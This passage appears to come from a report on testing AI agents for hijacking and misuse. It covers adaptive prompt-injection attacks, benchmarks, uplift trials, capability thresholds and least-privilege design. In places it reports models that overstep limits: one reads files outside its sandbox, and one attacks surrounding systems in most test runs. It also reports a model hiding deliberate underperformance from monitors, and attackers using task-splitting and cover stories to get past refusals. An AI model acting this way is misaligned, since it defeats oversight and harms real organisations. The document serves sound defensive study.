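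A real attacker isn't limited to that set. He can study the defence, try an attack, see how it fails and try again. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested how much difference this makes. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, took 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaking. The inventors of most of them had reported attack success rates close to zero.

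The researchers mainly used programs that generate many versions of an attack, score the defended model's response to each, and use the scores to write better versions. They also ran an online competition in which more than 500 people tried to get past the defences. Most of the 12 defences failed more than 90 percent of the time.

| Kind of defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
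| Instructions | The developer marks the trusted text, or repeats the user's request after the outside text | Above 95 percent, compared with as little as 1 percent for fixed attacks |
| Training | The developer trains the model on examples of attacks | 96 percent for MetaSecAlign, compared with 2 percent for fixed attacks |
| Filters | A separate model screens text for attacks | Above 90 percent for three filters and 71 percent for a fourth |
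| Hidden checks | In one version, the agent runs again with a different request, to see whether it takes the same actions | 76 percent for that version, and 95 percent once the attacker knew how it worked |

People did even better than the programs. On a selection of scenarios that both attempted, the automated search succeeded in 69 percent and the human competitors in all of them. This comparison slightly favors the humans, because they were credited with a success if any one of several hundred people found an attack.

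These rates don't predict how often an ordinary criminal would succeed. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power. In some tests, the attackers also saw a filter's confidence score after each attempt, which a stranger sending email wouldn't normally see. The researchers wanted to know whether anyone could break the defences, not how much work it would take. They accept that filters are useful against unsophisticated attacks. Most of the attacks Google found on the public web in early 2026 were unsophisticated.

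But the study does show that a score near zero on a fixed list is very weak evidence of safety. A developer may have trained its model on the same attacks or similar ones, and Ye and colleagues' results with disguised commands suggest that a model can learn to recognise familiar attacks without learning to resist new ones. Nasr and colleagues conclude that no test can prove a defence robust. The most testers can show is that they tried as hard as possible to break it and failed.

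All 12 defences are meant either to make the model resist malicious text or to detect that text. None of them limits what a hijacked agent can do, so the results aren't evidence against designs that do, such as CaMeL.

### The benchmarks that followed AgentDojo

Newer benchmarks use attacks that people wrote against recent models, but they also go out of date. The security firm Gray Swan built its Agent Red Teaming benchmark with the UK's AI Security Institute, using attacks from a contest in which thousands of people compete to break AI models. In May 2026, Anthropic reported that an attacker with 100 attempts had a 9.6 percent chance of success against Opus 4.8 on this benchmark. It also warned that the attacks and scenarios were written for earlier models and had become too easy for current ones. By July, Anthropic had stopped using the benchmark.

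Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published that month, uses a replacement that Gray Swan developed with the British and American AI security institutes and several AI companies. The replacement has 28 scenarios in which an attacker tries to cause irreversible harm, such as stealing private data or making a payment. Contestants looked for attacks, and the organisers kept 1,130 that worked well across different models.

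| Model | Chance that an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0 percent |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5 percent |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5 percent |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 20.0 percent |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (OpenAI) | 43.9 percent |

Anthropic published these results about its own models and its competitors', so they call for some caution. But it tested the Claude models without their extra safeguards, while the other companies' models may have had theirs, so the setup probably didn't favour Claude. More importantly, this is another fixed list of attacks, so it only shows how models compare on attacks that people had already found. Nasr and colleagues' results suggest that new attacks written for a particular model would succeed more often.

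Developers can avoid relying on a fixed list of attacks by paying people to attack the current model. Before releasing Opus 4.8, Anthropic and Gray Swan held a one-week contest with prizes for hijacking Claude and other companies' models in 12 scenarios. The contestants didn't know which model they were attacking. Opus 4.8 resisted the attacks better than comparable models from other companies but worse than its predecessor, Opus 4.7.

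Companies also report their results in ways that make comparison difficult. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 gives only one result for prompt injection, a robustness score of 0.963 against known attacks on connectors, which link the model to outside services. The previous model scored 0.998. If the score is the share of attacks that fail, the share that succeed rose from 0.2 percent to 3.7 percent. In the Gray Swan test, an attacker with 15 attempts had a 20.8 percent chance of success against GPT-5.5. Both figures could easily be accurate, but a customer who saw only one would judge the risk very differently depending on which it was.

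### One model with very different results

Anthropic has reported two success rates for attack attempts against Opus 4.8, 31.5 percent and less than 0.08 percent. The higher rate comes from the browser test in the May 2026 system card. Professional testers wrote attacks for 129 simulated web environments, and Anthropic tried each attack ten times. The model had no extra safeguards and used a setting called thinking, in which it reasons in writing before acting.

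The lower figure appears in Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely*, a support page for its browser agent. It gives a result of "less than 0.08%" in internal testing that combines known attack techniques, but doesn't name the test or state its size. The July system card reports a rate of 0.08 percent for Opus 4.8 in the same 129 environments with a stronger set of safeguards called auto mode. This was one success in what should have been 1,290 attempts, or 0.078 percent, so the support page is probably citing the same test.

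If so, both figures are for the same model facing the same attacks, and the 400-fold difference comes from the software around the model. In auto mode, probes inspect what the agent reads, and a separate classifier blocks actions that look dangerous. The probes are small detectors trained on the model's internal activity.

The table gives Opus 4.8's results with thinking switched on.

| Where the agent worked | Safeguards | Successful attempts | Scenarios with at least one success |
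|---|---|---|---|
| Web browser | None | 31.5 percent | 81 of 129 |
| Web browser | Those tested in May | 0.5 percent | 5 of 129 |
| Web browser | Auto mode | 0.08 percent | 1 of 129 |
| Coding | None | 7.03 percent | 23 of 40 |
| Coding | Those tested in May | 2.09 percent | 15 of 40 |
| Operating a computer by screen | None | 7.14 percent | 7 of 14 |
| Operating a computer by screen | Those tested in May | 5.11 percent | 8 of 14 |

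The safeguards worked far better in the browser than when the agent operated a whole computer, where they barely helped. The extra broken scenario in the last row comes from a single success in 200 attempts, so it may be chance. The rows don't show which kind of work is safest, because the coding and computer tests allowed 200 attempts per scenario instead of ten and used an automated attacker instead of attacks written by professionals.

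A developer building an email assistant on Opus 4.8 can't assume that the 0.08 percent figure applies to its product, because auto mode is a feature of Anthropic's products. Unless the developer adds something comparable, the 31.5 percent figure may be closer to what its users face. But browser attacks differ from email attacks, so only a test of the finished assistant would give a reliable figure.

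Even for Anthropic's own products, 0.08 percent could be too low. The professionals developed their attacks against Opus 4.7, and Anthropic then reused them on Opus 4.8, so the attacks were in effect a fixed list when Anthropic tried them on Opus 4.8 in auto mode. Anthropic acknowledges that these attacks may miss weaknesses specific to the newer model. It argues that auto mode should be harder to beat than a single filter because an attack has to defeat the probes and the classifier independently. Nasr and colleagues got past several filters combined, but they didn't test this system, so nobody outside Anthropic can be sure how it would do against an attacker who had studied it.

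Anthropic can also argue that its tests are harsher than real life. Its July card points out that real attackers usually can't practise on the exact system they want to attack, and that repeated attempts make them easier to detect. This argument is stronger for a private company system than for a browser agent that anyone can subscribe to and practise on.

A newer or more capable model can be easier to hijack. When Anthropic replaced Opus 4.7 with Opus 4.8, the success rate for attacks on an agent operating a computer without safeguards rose from 0.46 percent to 7.14 percent. In the browser test, also without safeguards, 29.7 percent of attempts succeeded against Claude Mythos 5, compared with 0.93 percent against the less capable Claude Sonnet 5. So a developer that switches its email assistant to a stronger model needs to repeat the hijacking tests, even if it doesn't change any tools or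 permissions.

### How small rates add up

A success rate of 0.08 percent sounds negligible, but an attacker can try many times. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 0.0008 probability of success, an attacker has about an 8 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts and about a 55 percent chance in 1,000. Sending 1,000 emails costs a criminal almost nothing. Anthropic wrote, about earlier tests of its browser agent, that even a 1 percent success rate is a meaningful risk.

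The rate is also uncertain because it comes from a single success in 1,290 attempts. If the attempts were independent, the true rate could be as high as 0.37 percent at 95 percent confidence, and 1,000 attempts at that rate would almost certainly include a success.

An attack may still work some of the time even if it fails in every test. Suppose 300 independent attempts all fail. If the true success rate were 1 percent, this would happen about 5 percent of the time, since 0.99 to the power of 300 is roughly 0.05. The test therefore rules out success rates above about 1 percent at 95 percent confidence, but not lower rates. When every attempt fails, a tester can estimate this upper limit by dividing three by the number of attempts. To show at the same confidence that fewer than one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, a developer needs about 3,000 attempts with no successes.

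All of this depends on the attempts being independent, and in practice they often aren't. If each attempt against Opus 4.8 had an independent 31.5 percent chance of success, ten attempts would have broken about 98 percent of the browser scenarios, but they broke 63 percent. No attempt succeeded in 48 of the scenarios, and about half succeeded in the rest. Trying again helps much less when the model reliably resists a particular attack.

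The same thing happened in an earlier Gray Swan test of Claude Opus 4.5. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that attackers succeeded 4.7 percent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 percent with ten and 63 percent with 100. If the attempts had been independent, the success rate would have been about 38 percent with ten, which is fairly close to the actual rate, but over 99 percent with 100.

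So the formula can exaggerate the danger from an attacker who keeps sending the same text. It can also understate the danger, because a good attacker learns from each failure, and his hundredth attempt may be much more likely to work than his first. Nasr and colleagues' programs succeeded by improving in this way.

For a product with many users, the more serious problem is that an attacker can easily reuse a successful attack. If he finds a text that reliably hijacks the email assistant, he can send it to every customer, and it will probably work on a large share of them because they all use the same model. A developer with 100,000 customers might take a rate of 0.08 percent to mean about 80 hijacked inboxes if each customer received one malicious email, but the actual number could stay close to zero for months and then reach tens of thousands in a day. The developer may be able to block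 the text after detecting the attack, so the damage also depends on how quickly the developer detects it.

The number of scenarios can matter more than the number of attempts, because attempts in the same scenario tend to succeed or fail together. Opus 5 in auto mode resisted every attack in the browser test. If the 1,290 attempts were independent, this result would rule out a true attack success rate above about 0.23 percent. But if each of the 129 scenarios counts as one observation, as many as 2.3 percent of similar scenarios could be vulnerable.

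The developer of the email assistant faces the same problem when it plans its tests. If it tried 50 attacks on the send tool in each of 60 scenarios and all 3,000 attempts failed, up to 5 percent of similar scenarios might still be open to attack. Lowering that figure to 1 percent would take about 300 different scenarios, and repeating the original 60 wouldn't help. Even then, the result would apply only to attacks no better than the ones the testers had tried.

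## Testing whether users could misuse a new feature

Making an email assistant almost impossible to hijack doesn't prevent misuse, in which the attacker is the customer. A fraudster who buys the assistant writes its instructions himself and approves its messages when asked.

Most of the limits that protect users from hijacking, such as narrow permissions, do little for a fraudster's victims, because the inbox being protected is the fraudster's own. If the assistant can reply only to people already in a conversation, he can copy its drafts into an ordinary mail program and send them to strangers. A daily cap on messages would slow him down until he opened more accounts.

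Misuse is also harder to recognise than hijacking. In a hijacking test, software can check whether a login code went to an outside address. But a letter demanding payment of an overdue invoice reads the same whether or not anyone owes the money. According to *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026), research on misuse has mostly examined explicit requests for something harmful, and has rarely examined requests for a harmless service, such as a translation, in which the user supplies harmful material.

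The developer needs to know whether the assistant would help a fraudster, and how much more the fraudster could do with that help than without it. Researchers call this difference uplift.

### Uplift depends on the comparison

Uplift is the chance that someone causes a given harm with the new feature, minus the chance that he causes it with the tools he already has:

uplift = P(harm with the feature) − P(harm with existing tools)

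Suppose a fraudster using the new send tool has a 30 percent chance of getting at least one firm to pay a false invoice within a month. The other figures in the table are also invented.

| What the fraudster could use instead | His chance without the send tool | Uplift from the send tool |
|---|---|---|
| A search engine and a mail program | 10 percent | 20 points |
| The same, plus a chatbot that writes the letters | 24 percent | 6 points |
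| A rival company's agent that already sends mail | 29 percent | 1 point |

All three answers are correct, and a developer in a hurry will prefer the last one, which compares the new feature with a rival's agent. That comparison is fair if criminals can get the rival's agent. But if every company measures its new feature against the latest product on the market, each can find very little uplift while the total uplift keeps growing. Ten releases that each add 3 points add 30 points in total. A developer can guard against this by also comparing each release with a fixed baseline, such as the tools people had before agents existed.

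An agent can help a fraudster a lot even if its letters are no better than his. If each firm has a 1 in 200 chance of paying, independently of the others, a fraudster who writes to 20 firms has about a 10 percent chance of finding at least one victim. If an agent lets him write to 500, his chance rises to about 92 percent. A test that compares only the quality of the letters would not measure this increase.

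### Does the agent agree to help?

The easiest way to test for misuse is to give the agent harmful tasks and record what it does. *AgentHarm* (2024), by Andriushchenko and colleagues, was an early benchmark of this kind. Its tasks require an agent to use several tools in sequence, because a chatbot that refuses a single harmful question may still carry out a longer harmful task. The researchers kept 30 percent of the tasks private so that developers couldn't train on them. They also found that simple jailbreaks could get agents to carry out malicious tasks without leaving the agents too confused to finish.

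*AgentHarm* measures both willingness and ability to carry out harmful tasks, so an agent can get a low score because it refuses or because it agrees but does the task badly. The difference matters when a developer switches to a stronger model, because an agent that always agreed could then start doing harmful tasks well.

Later benchmarks address some of the gaps. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) pairs each harmful request with a similar harmless one, using 101 pairs for *AgentHarm* and 215 for two other benchmarks. A developer can use pairs like these to check whether an assistant that refuses to invoice an imaginary debtor still invoices a real one.

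The DecomposedHarm benchmark extends *AgentHarm* to harmful jobs that the user has split into smaller steps. Asking an agent to look up who handles a firm's accounts is ordinary, as is asking it to draft a payment reminder, so catching a fraud that combines them requires looking at the steps together. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) uses these tasks to test monitors, which are programs that watch an agent for misuse. The monitors flagged a large share of users whose harmful request the agent was about to refuse anyway, so some of their apparent successes would only interrupt people or create work for human reviewers.

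Companies run their own versions of these tests. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports on an agent that could browse the web, run code and connect to a user's accounts. The agent correctly refused 98.5 percent of tasks that invaded someone's privacy and 97 percent of banned financial tasks such as gambling. But as with hijacking, a new product can do worse than an old one. The agent correctly refused only 89 percent of high-stakes financial tasks such as account transfers, compared with 98 percent for one version of Operator, OpenAI's earlier browsing agent.

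A model that refuses more harmful requests usually refuses more harmless ones too. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test by SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks. With its safeguards on, GPT-6 Astra refused 82.9 percent of the requests SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. But the share of harmless requests it allowed fell from 99 percent to 95.3 percent. At those rates, a biologist who asks 20 harmless questions a day would go from about one refusal a week to about one a day.

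### Does the model have the skill?

Developers also test what the model could do if it cooperated fully, because a refusal rate doesn't measure what happens when someone gets past the refusals. They sometimes use a "helpful-only" version, trained to be useful but not to refuse. When they use the ordinary version, they have to decide how to score questions it won't answer.

OpenAI counts such refusals as correct answers, so the score is an upper limit on the model's skill. OpenAI tested Astra's knowledge of laboratory biology in four ways and based each test's threshold on how human experts performed.

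| What the questions cover | Score | Score with refusals counted as correct | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology experiments that went wrong | 55.8 percent | 63.1 percent | 31 percent |
| Errors in published lab protocols | 41.4 percent | 45.4 percent | 54 percent |
| Hands-on knowledge, in multiple choice | 63.3 percent | 90.0 percent | 80 percent |
| Errors in unpublished lab protocols | 48.4 percent | 63.5 percent | 36.4 percent |

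Astra passes two of the thresholds on its ordinary score. It passes a third, on the hands-on questions, only if refusals count as correct. OpenAI's choice to count them that way is sensible when the aim is to avoid underestimating a danger, but it can also make a model appear more skilled because its developer trained it to refuse more.

Memorisation can also make scores misleading. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI suspects that the model had partly memorised old flaws from its training data. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled and used a different one. OpenAI built a second version of the test from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended, and Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol.

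A low score may not be reassuring either. When OpenAI pushed Astra to do badly on purpose, the model could hide this from the systems that read its reasoning. OpenAI has mostly seen this behaviour when it instructed the model to evade monitoring, so it isn't evidence that Astra deliberately failed any of these tests, but it does make a low score weaker evidence that a model is safe.

These tests involve only the model. They can't measure uplift, because they have no participants attempting a task and no comparison with other tools. A model might answer virology questions better than most virologists and still be of little use to someone with no laboratory experience.

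### Expert red teaming

Specialists can judge whether a model's answers would be useful in practice. Anthropic asked experts in biological and chemical defence to develop dangerous scenarios with a helpful-only version of its model Claude Mythos 5.1, and published the results in September 2026. The experts rated the uplift on a scale from 0, for nothing beyond textbooks and a simple web search, to 4, for rare insights that only a few people in the world could offer.

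The biologists gave the model a median score of 2, which means it saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in neighbouring fields. Two chemists rated it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0. No expert Anthropic has consulted has given any model a 4.

Experts can notice things that no multiple-choice test would reveal. Mythos 5.1 gave overoptimistic assessments of its plans until someone challenged it, and some of its figures were guesses. Users who knew the subject caught these mistakes, while others kept working from them. This suggests an expert's rating could overstate how much the model would help a beginner.

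The ratings are still opinions, and the chemists' disagreement shows how widely they can differ. The experts also had no control group. In a related exercise, seven of nine participants said they couldn't have completed a task in agricultural biology without the model, but nobody gave the same task to a similar team without it. People often misjudge how much a tool has helped them, and only a controlled trial can check their estimates.

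### A trial with 153 beginners

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of this kind. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with almost no laboratory experience to two groups: 77 could use language models and the internet, and 76 could use only the internet. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked in a real laboratory on five tasks that together imitate making a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught them the techniques. The staff who assessed their samples didn't know which group each person was in.

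The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people with language models did so (5.2 percent), compared with five without them (6.6 percent), so the measured uplift was minus 1.4 percentage points.

Nine successes are too few to support a firm conclusion, so this result doesn't show that language models are useless to beginners. If two more people in the first group had succeeded, it would have come out ahead. Hong and colleagues' 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio of the success rate with language models to the rate without them runs from 0.24 to 2.62. If the true rate without language models is 6.6 percent, the rate with them could be from about 1.6 to 17 percent.

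The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8 percent without language models and 40.4 percent with them. The tasks turned out to be much harder than expected, so the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and about a 75 percent chance of detecting a tripling.

There were signs of a modest benefit. In the cell task, 68.8 percent of the people with language models succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of those without, a difference that just missed statistical significance. People with language models also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. When the researchers pooled all the tasks in a statistical model, they estimated that language models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62, and concluded that an effect above 2.6 is unlikely. However, they devised this analysis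 after the low success rates had weakened the planned one, and it describes an average task rather than the whole sequence.

The participants' experience also explains some of the gap between test scores and practical help. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, probably because manual skills are easier to learn by watching someone. The models often proposed incorrect DNA sequences, and 40 percent of the participants with access to them never uploaded a picture of their work to the models. People who used the models more didn't do better in the cell task.

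The control group had no language models, and the researchers blocked AI summaries in search results. The trial therefore estimates what the models of mid-2025 added to the ordinary internet. A company releasing a model today might instead want to know what its new model adds to the models people already have. The researchers also switched off the models' safety classifiers, so the trial measured uplift without one of the usual safeguards.

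Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case, because models improve and people get better at using them. They also didn't test models with extra tools, such as connections to automated laboratory equipment. This makes the result less useful to developers of agents, because a new feature may carry out the steps the beginners failed at.

A trial for the email assistant would be easier to run. Volunteers could send false invoices to other volunteers who had agreed to receive some over the following months. But the developer would need nearly 700 volunteers sending invoices in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 10 to 15 percent. A small company can't run a trial this large for every feature, so it will usually have to rely on the cheaper methods, which don't measure uplift directly.

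### Capability thresholds

The largest AI companies face the same problem, but the possible harms are far worse, so they decide in advance which abilities would be dangerous enough to require stronger safeguards. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company doesn't release a model that reaches the "High" level until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. A model that reaches "Critical" also needs safeguards during development, even if the company doesn't plan to release it.

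According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, an internal group reviews one report on the model's capabilities and another on its safeguards. The group then assesses the risk that remains with the safeguards in place and advises OpenAI's leaders on whether to release the model. In August, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting its safety rules, but the company still used the framework's levels when it released Astra in September.

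Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy works similarly. For chemical and biological weapons, it has two thresholds, CB-1 and CB-2.

| Threshold | What a model at this level can do |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, High in biology | Give a beginner meaningful help in causing severe biological harm |
| OpenAI, Critical in cybersecurity | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a broad goal |
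| Anthropic, CB-1 | Significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain known weapons and use them |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | Replace the rare experts whom a well-resourced team would need to develop a new weapon |

Two of these definitions use the words "meaningful" and "significantly" for the amount of uplift but give no number. Hong and colleagues note that there's no consensus on how much uplift for a beginner counts as meaningful. Even a perfect trial might not settle whether a model had crossed such a threshold, because people could disagree about whether a 1.4-fold improvement was enough.

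The thresholds also cover only catastrophic harm. The email assistant could help a fraudster steal from a thousand small firms without approaching any threshold, so the developer has to set a separate limit for ordinary crime. OpenAI did this in part for ChatGPT agent by including account transfers among the tasks the agent should refuse, however well it could perform them.

### ChatGPT agent and GPT-6 Astra

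ChatGPT agent, released in July 2025, was the first product that OpenAI treated as High in biology, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a beginner cause severe biological harm, and described the rating as a precaution. AI Lab Watch's *ChatGPT Agent* notes that the agent scored about the same as earlier models such as o3 on OpenAI's dangerous-capability tests. It also notes that OpenAI was arguing for the first time that a system was safe because of its safeguards, not just because it lacked the ability to do serious harm.

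Hong and colleagues' trial was running that same summer, and o3 was among the models that participants could use. The trial could easily have missed a doubling of the odds, and OpenAI had to decide before anyone knew the outcome, so the result doesn't show that OpenAI was too cautious. Under the rating, OpenAI still released the agent but added safeguards. That was a much smaller burden than holding the product back, so the company didn't need strong evidence to justify the rating.

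With Astra, OpenAI had much stronger evidence. On 7 August 2026, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced that OpenAI couldn't rule out that the model had reached Critical in cybersecurity. OpenAI's experts then had Astra look for unknown flaws in a widely used browser and an operating system. They supervised it but didn't give it any ideas. Astra produced a working attack on the browser after 29 hours, though on a version that lacked some of the usual protections, and needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. Attacking the operating system took less than 12 hours. OpenAI reported the flaws to the software's maintainers.

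The outside evidence is less clear. The security firm Irregular found that Astra solved 86 of 226 difficult hacking challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI's definition of Critical requires success against "many" hardened systems, but its published examples are one browser and one operating system. The rating therefore involved some judgement, but it was probably right. A model that can succeed against two hardened systems in a few days may well succeed against more, and underrating it would be far more dangerous than overrating it.

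According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened its protections. It then released the model but withheld the most advanced cyber functions from ordinary users. A small group of testers got those functions first, and vetted defenders were to follow through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

This restriction has a large effect. In OpenAI's tests, Astra with its standard settings completed only 2.4 percent of requests to demonstrate that a software flaw was exploitable, compared with 92 percent with Daybreak Blue. Defenders need such demonstrations to decide which flaws to fix first, but attackers can use them to break in. OpenAI can't tell from a request whether it came from a defender or an attacker, so it checks the user's identity.

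Identity checks also have weaknesses. OpenAI's threat model includes criminals who take over a trusted user's account, and users who split a harmful project across several accounts so that each part looks acceptable. OpenAI requires individual users of Daybreak Blue to turn on stronger account security, and it moves accounts it considers risky to a stricter setting.

### One model with two levels of safeguards

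Anthropic had already separated its users in this way in June 2026, when it released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted, to a small group. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Fable 5 passed certain requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to an older, less capable model.

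Their successors, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, came out on 1 September. Fable 5.1 is available to everyone and blocks various risky tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 relaxes some of these blocks for people and organisations that Anthropic has vetted. eWeek's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.1 was initially limited to certain organisations in the United States.

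Anthropic treats the model as having reached CB-1 but judges, with some uncertainty, that it falls short of CB-2. It cites the model's weak original ideas and its tendency to make mistakes that only an expert would catch. Even so, the company restricts access to some advanced biology, as it did for Mythos 5. This is reasonable given the uncertainty, because precautions would come too late if the company waited until it was sure the model had crossed the threshold.

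Anthropic was less strict about another result. It tested whether a helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 could run an online influence campaign, and the score fell within the range it associates with its second tier for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because the test seems to have become too easy and the targets were simulated. Both objections are fair, but if a company can set aside a test once a model scores high on it, the test can only support a release. Anthropic would have had a stronger case if it had replaced the test before it needed the result.

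Splitting a model into two versions lets a company give defenders a powerful tool without giving it to everyone. But the public version is only as safe as its filters, because the model still has the dangerous skill. Anthropic found no jailbreak of critical severity for Fable 5.1 and deliberately set its filters to block some harmless work. The email assistant's developer could use a similar arrangement, letting new customers write to only a few strangers a day and raising the limit for businesses whose identity it has checked.

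### How people have misused agents

The best-documented misuse of AI agents so far has been in hacking and extortion. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand ransoms. In November, it reported that a group it believed with high confidence to be working for the Chinese state had used Claude Code in September to try to break into about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. The group succeeded in a small number of cases.

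Anthropic estimated that the agent did 80 to 90 percent of the work, and that people stepped in at a few important decisions. The attackers told Claude that it was working for a legitimate security firm, and divided the operation into small tasks that each seemed harmless. Claude made mistakes, such as claiming to have found passwords that didn't work. Anthropic banned the accounts and notified the organisations affected. Its report gave outsiders little technical detail to check its account against. As a company that sells AI for security, Anthropic has some interest in making such attacks sound impressive, but it also had an obvious reason not to publicise the misuse of its own product.

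If the account is right, several common tests would have missed this misuse. A benchmark that presents the whole crime in one request doesn't measure what happens when the attacker splits it into smaller requests, and a trial with beginners doesn't measure how much an agent helps a professional team, which already has the skills and mainly gains speed and volume. The warning signs also came late, as OpenAI first treated one of its models as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, months after a rival's agent had helped spies break into real organisations.

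Developers have applied some of these lessons. OpenAI now looks for harmful patterns across a user's conversations, and its scenarios for Astra include small criminal groups as well as well-funded ones. But the attackers' cover story still works on some models. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 is somewhat more likely than Claude Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation that it can't verify.

The record of misuse is weaker evidence about biology. The lack of a known attack does not show that the biological thresholds are unnecessary, since a single success could kill a great many people. But a company that concentrates its testing on rare catastrophes may neglect crimes that its customers are already committing. Most developers of agents should test for fraud and intrusion first.

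### Testing without harming anyone

Testers often have to switch off a model's safeguards to find out what it could do if misused. The model is then at its most dangerous, and testers may have told it to attack something. In 2026, agents under test reached systems belonging to several real organisations, including Hugging Face. In July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, as the Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

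OpenAI believes that the safeguards in its products would have prevented the Hugging Face incident. If so, the company's laboratory was less safe than its products. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks to improve isolation and monitoring. It also built a new test from the hardest tasks in the original one to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems when it couldn't solve its assigned problem. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56 percent of runs without its safeguards, and Astra never did.

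A model that behaves better in a simulation still needs to be contained. An outside partner testing Mythos 5.1 saw the model exploit a flaw in its test environment to read files outside that environment. Anthropic considered the incident minor, but the company has raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" because the year's testing incidents left it less certain.

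The safest tests don't use real systems. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, a language model writes all the tool outputs, so the agent's emails are never sent. This is enough to test whether an agent agrees to commit fraud, but not whether an attack would work on real software. To find that out, testers have to give the agent real programs to attack, on machines that can't connect to anyone else's. The email assistant's developer can do most of its misuse testing with invented firms and the same kind of fake mail system it would use to test for hijacking, so that no fraudulent invoice reaches anyone who might pay it.

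## Limiting what an agent can do by design

A developer can use tests to estimate how often attacks on the email assistant will succeed, but testing can't bring that rate down to zero. The developer therefore also has to decide how much damage a successful attack can do, and can limit it in advance by restricting what the assistant is able to do.

A deterministic control is a limit that ordinary software enforces whatever the model outputs. If the mail server refuses to send more than 50 of the assistant's messages a day, a hijacker can send at most 50, however persuasive his hidden text is. A probabilistic control works only some of the time. A classifier that looks for scam letters might catch 95 percent of them, but an attacker can keep rewriting his letter until it gets through.

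Deterministic controls can firmly limit which data an agent reaches, whom it contacts and how much it does, but they are poor at judging content. A mail server can count messages and check addresses, but it can't determine whether an invoice is genuine, whereas a classifier can at least make a good guess. Deterministic controls also help against overreach. Summer Yue's agent lost its instruction to ask before acting, which would have mattered much less if the agent had never had permission to delete mail.

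### Where the controls go

The Frontier Model Forum divides an agent into the model, the system-level guardrails around it, the harness and the tools. Controls on the model itself are probabilistic. For example, a model trained to rank its developer's instructions above those in a stranger's text will usually, but not always, do so.

Guardrails around the model can be deterministic, such as a sandbox, a list of readable folders or a block on network traffic, or probabilistic, such as classifiers that check the agent's input, output or internal activity. The harness is a natural place for logging and checks because every action passes through it. It also handles the agent's memory, so it can preserve a false note or drop an instruction. Some developers keep a directory of vetted tools and let users try any other tool in a sandbox before it gets access to real data.

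The forum recommends combining the two types of control, because deterministic controls alone may reduce the agent's usefulness too much. It also advises against relying on detection alone, and values limits that nobody can override by manipulating the text the model reads. For the email assistant, a rule about who may receive mail therefore belongs in the send tool, because an attacker could manipulate the model into breaking the rule if it were only in the model's instructions.

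### Least privilege for the email assistant

In the worst case, an attacker exploits the assistant to take over the user's other accounts through password-reset links, and to trick colleagues into sending money by messaging them from the user's address. Least privilege can remove much of this risk, although each measure leaves some of it in place.

| Measure | What the hijacker loses | What he can still do |
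|---|---|---|
| Narrow permissions: the assistant can't open password-reset mail and can reply only within existing conversations | Most account takeovers, and mail to his own address | Deceive people already in a conversation, including one he started |
| Short-lived credentials: access to the mailbox ends with the task | Use of a stolen login the next day | Anything he can finish during the task |
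| Isolation: the assistant runs apart from the user's files and browser | Her documents and the sites she is logged in to | Read the mailbox |
| Limits on outward traffic: the assistant can open only approved web addresses | Theft through a web address that contains the data | Theft through email |
| A separate identity: the assistant has its own account and sends from its own address | The trust that colleagues place in her address, and the chance to pass off his actions as hers | Write to people who trust the assistant too |

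The first measure needs software that recognises password-reset mail by its sender or subject, and the software would miss some of it. The last measure would annoy users who want their mail to look as if they wrote it. Even with all five measures in place, the hijacker could change the account number on an invoice that the user asked the assistant to send.

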